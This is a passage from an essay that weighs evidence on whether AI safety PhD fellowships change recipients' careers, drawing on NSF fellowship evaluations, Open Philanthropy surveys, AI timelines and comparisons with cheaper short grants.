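| First job in academic research | 54% | 48% | 4.3 points |
| First job on the tenure track | 11% | 11% | None detected |

The estimated effects are smaller than the raw differences because they also adjust for students' backgrounds and the quality of their departments. These estimates imply that about one winner in 40 finished a PhD because of the award.

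Winners also published somewhat more. The increase was about 11% of the sample's average, on a measure that adjusts for the number of co-authors. The award did not increase the number of papers among the tenth of students who published most, though there was weak evidence that it increased citations. This matters for the AI fellowships, which choose people who are likely to be in that top tenth. But Graddy-Reed and colleagues identified the top tenth partly by what students published after the award, so the result can't show what would happen if a funder picked such students in advance.

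The award made winners about four percentage points more likely to publish with their adviser, which does not support the worry that outside money cuts students off from their advisers. This may be good for their training, but it also fits the forum commenter's view that students with their own money still work on what interests the adviser.

In a separate evaluation, *Evaluation of the National Science Foundation's Graduate Research Fellowship Program*, Bartolone, Halverson and colleagues (2014) asked students directly about their freedom. They surveyed more than 10,000 winners and runners-up from 1994 to 2011, with a response rate of 78%. To estimate the award's effect, they compared only people whose applications had received the same quality rating, and weighted each person's responses to balance their backgrounds.

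Winners reported slightly more opportunity to choose their own research projects. The effect was 0.10 standard deviations, so the average winner had more choice than 54% of the runners-up. Winners were no more likely to change field and did not find it easier to change adviser. They also reported slightly less training. The largest benefit was a higher rate of finishing a PhD within ten years, with an effect size of 0.44, which the evaluators called medium. Among those who finished, winners and runners-up took about the same time.

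The survey also gives some support to the claim that good candidates have other options. About half of the winners from 2009 to 2011 in most physical science and engineering fields, including computer science, thought another fellowship was more desirable, usually because it paid more or had more prestige. For everyone else, the usual alternative was an assistantship. Graddy-Reed and colleagues cite figures showing that in 2018, 36% of American science and engineering doctorates had been funded mainly by research assistantships and 21% by teaching assistantships. A strong applicant who doesn't win a fellowship is therefore more likely to do a PhD with less freedom than to miss out on one altogether.

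Earlier studies, summarised in a report by the National Science Foundation, also found that winners did better than runners-up with the same rating. All these comparisons assume that the two groups were equally promising. If the foundation tended to pick slightly stronger people from among the equally rated applicants, the true effect is smaller than the estimate.

For AI safety, the comparison could also miss some of the benefit. Students put honorable mentions on their CVs, so comparing winners with runners-up leaves out part of the effect of prestige. If an award makes a whole department take a subject more seriously, it also helps the runners-up there, which shrinks the difference between the groups. The science foundation's fellowship doesn't require students to work on any particular problem, so a fellowship that pays only for AI safety could have a much larger effect on what students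 study, especially if they want the money more than they want to study something else.

Open Philanthropy must have had a list of the applicants it nearly chose, but comparing them with its 41 fellows would have involved too few people to detect a modest effect. Suppose 60% of the fellows and 50% of 41 equally good runners-up became safety researchers. That ten-point difference would have a standard error of about eleven points, so chance alone could easily produce it. The true difference would have to be more than 20 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. A funder could still learn a lot by asking each runner-up who paid for their PhD and whether they kept to the topic they had proposed.

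### What funders have asked

Open Philanthropy surveyed people about what had influenced their careers, though not specifically its PhD fellows. Rose explains in *Introduction & Takeaways* that it invited people whom staff and advisers expected to do a lot of good, most of them involved or interested in work on humanity's long-term future. In autumn 2020, 217 people replied. Open Philanthropy asked them to describe how they came to this work, and then to name the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do.

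The survey addressed the counterfactual by asking respondents to compare themselves with people of similar ability and background, such as siblings or classmates, and later to say whether something else would have had the same effect if a particular event had not happened. On one measure, organisations received about 40% of the credit, conversations and other personal contact 30%, books and other writing 15%, and local groups and discussion forums 10%. The large share for personal contact makes it plausible that a community of fellows could matter, if the fellows meet.

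The survey is poor evidence about the fellowship. Most of the influences it recorded dated from 2015 to 2018, and Open Philanthropy named its first class of fellows only in 2018. Respondents first heard of the relevant ideas at an average age of 20, before most people start a PhD. Rose also warns that the survey mainly captured success stories and included very few people who had considered this work and then done something else. Open Philanthropy advised readers to mostly ignore its place in the rankings, because it ran the survey, could see who wrote each answer, and didn't know whether respondents were crediting it for other organisations it funded.

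The funder ran a similar survey in 2023. A member of its staff describes both surveys in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* and concludes, partly from them, that earlier efforts to bring people into the field had "large and predictable effects" on those who now work in AI safety. The author's team funds such efforts. The conclusion covers a wide range of programmes, so it could be true even if the PhD fellowship had very little effect.

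Individual recipients sometimes give more useful answers. Bryce Cai, who received career transition money from Coefficient Giving, estimates that his move into AI safety would have taken several months longer without it. The claim is specific and fairly modest, though it appears among success stories on the funder's own website. If funders asked every PhD fellow what difference the money made, and published the disappointing answers too, readers would at least know what the fellows believe.

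### Whether a PhD takes too long

A student who starts a five-year PhD in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031. They could easily take longer, since the science foundation's fellows who completed a doctorate took 5.95 years on average. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, when this student would be in their second year. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had mitigated ten alignment failures chosen for the exercise. If AI systems soon do most AI safety research, a funder might achieve more by paying people who can contribute now.

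OpenAI's date is a target, and companies often miss targets. Anthropic's result is more concrete, but working on a failure someone has already chosen is only part of safety research. Researchers also have to discover failures nobody has noticed and judge whether a solution will still work in a more capable system. Forecasts of when AI could do all this range from a few years to several decades. A funder that spent nothing on PhDs would be relying heavily on the early forecasts being right.

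Students also do research before they graduate. *CoopEval*, for example, appeared the year after Emanuel Tewolde won his award, though he was already a PhD student by then and a beginner might take longer. In the study by Graddy-Reed and colleagues, winners began to publish noticeably more than runners-up about three years after the award, and students' first papers with their advisers came after about four. Those figures cover journal articles in all the sciences by people who applied before 2006. Machine learning conferences publish much faster than journals, but most first-year students are still learning how to do research.

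The usual argument for universities is that they train teachers and produce critics who don't work for AI companies. Several former fellows, including Raghunathan, Jin and Fong, already hold university posts. Independent critics may become more important if companies use their own AI systems to check whether those systems are safe. But someone who starts a PhD in 2026 is unlikely to be a professor much before 2033, so if powerful AI arrives by 2028, they will have to act as a critic while still a student.

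A funder worried about time could choose students close to the end of their PhDs, as Open Philanthropy did with Adam Gleave. These students can do useful work straight away, but they have usually settled on a topic and a supervisor, so the award is less likely to change either. The funder could also commit money for one year at a time, as the Cooperative AI Foundation does, and stop if PhDs no longer seem worthwhile. Students would then have less security, which is a main benefit of a long fellowship.

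### What else the money could buy

The Open Phil AI Fellowship averaged $212,000 per person, while the science foundation's award now pays $53,000 a year for three years, or $159,000, according to Texas State University's *NSF Graduate Research Fellowship* page. Shorter support costs less. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects, gave Joar Skalse $10,000 to learn machine learning so that he could start productive safety research sooner, according to its *August 2019* grant report. Earlier that year it gave $30,000 to Nikhil Kunapuli, an independent safety researcher, according to its *April 2019* report.

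One average Open Phil fellowship cost as much as 21 grants the size of Skalse's or seven the size of Kunapuli's. These grants are only a rough guide to the cost of a short fellowship such as MATS, because MATS also has to organise mentors and run a programme, and prices have risen since 2019.

Short grants are cheaper, so they can be worthwhile even if they rarely change a career. If one PhD fellowship in ten produces an additional safety researcher, a $30,000 grant would need to do so only about one time in 70 to produce as many per dollar. This comparison favours short grants too much if a PhD teaches skills that a few months can't, or if the researchers it produces are much better. A PhD fellowship also pays for several years of research, so some of the extra cost buys more work.

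The same person can receive both kinds of support at different stages, as with the Cooperative AI fellows who came through MATS. If one of them later becomes a leading safety researcher, both programmes could count that person as a success, and adding their totals together would count the same career twice.

Cost may also become less important. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* expects much more money for AI safety soon, partly from Anthropic shareholders, and thinks good opportunities to spend it will then be scarcer than the money. In that case, PhD fellowships would be limited more by the number of willing supervisors than by the cost of stipends.
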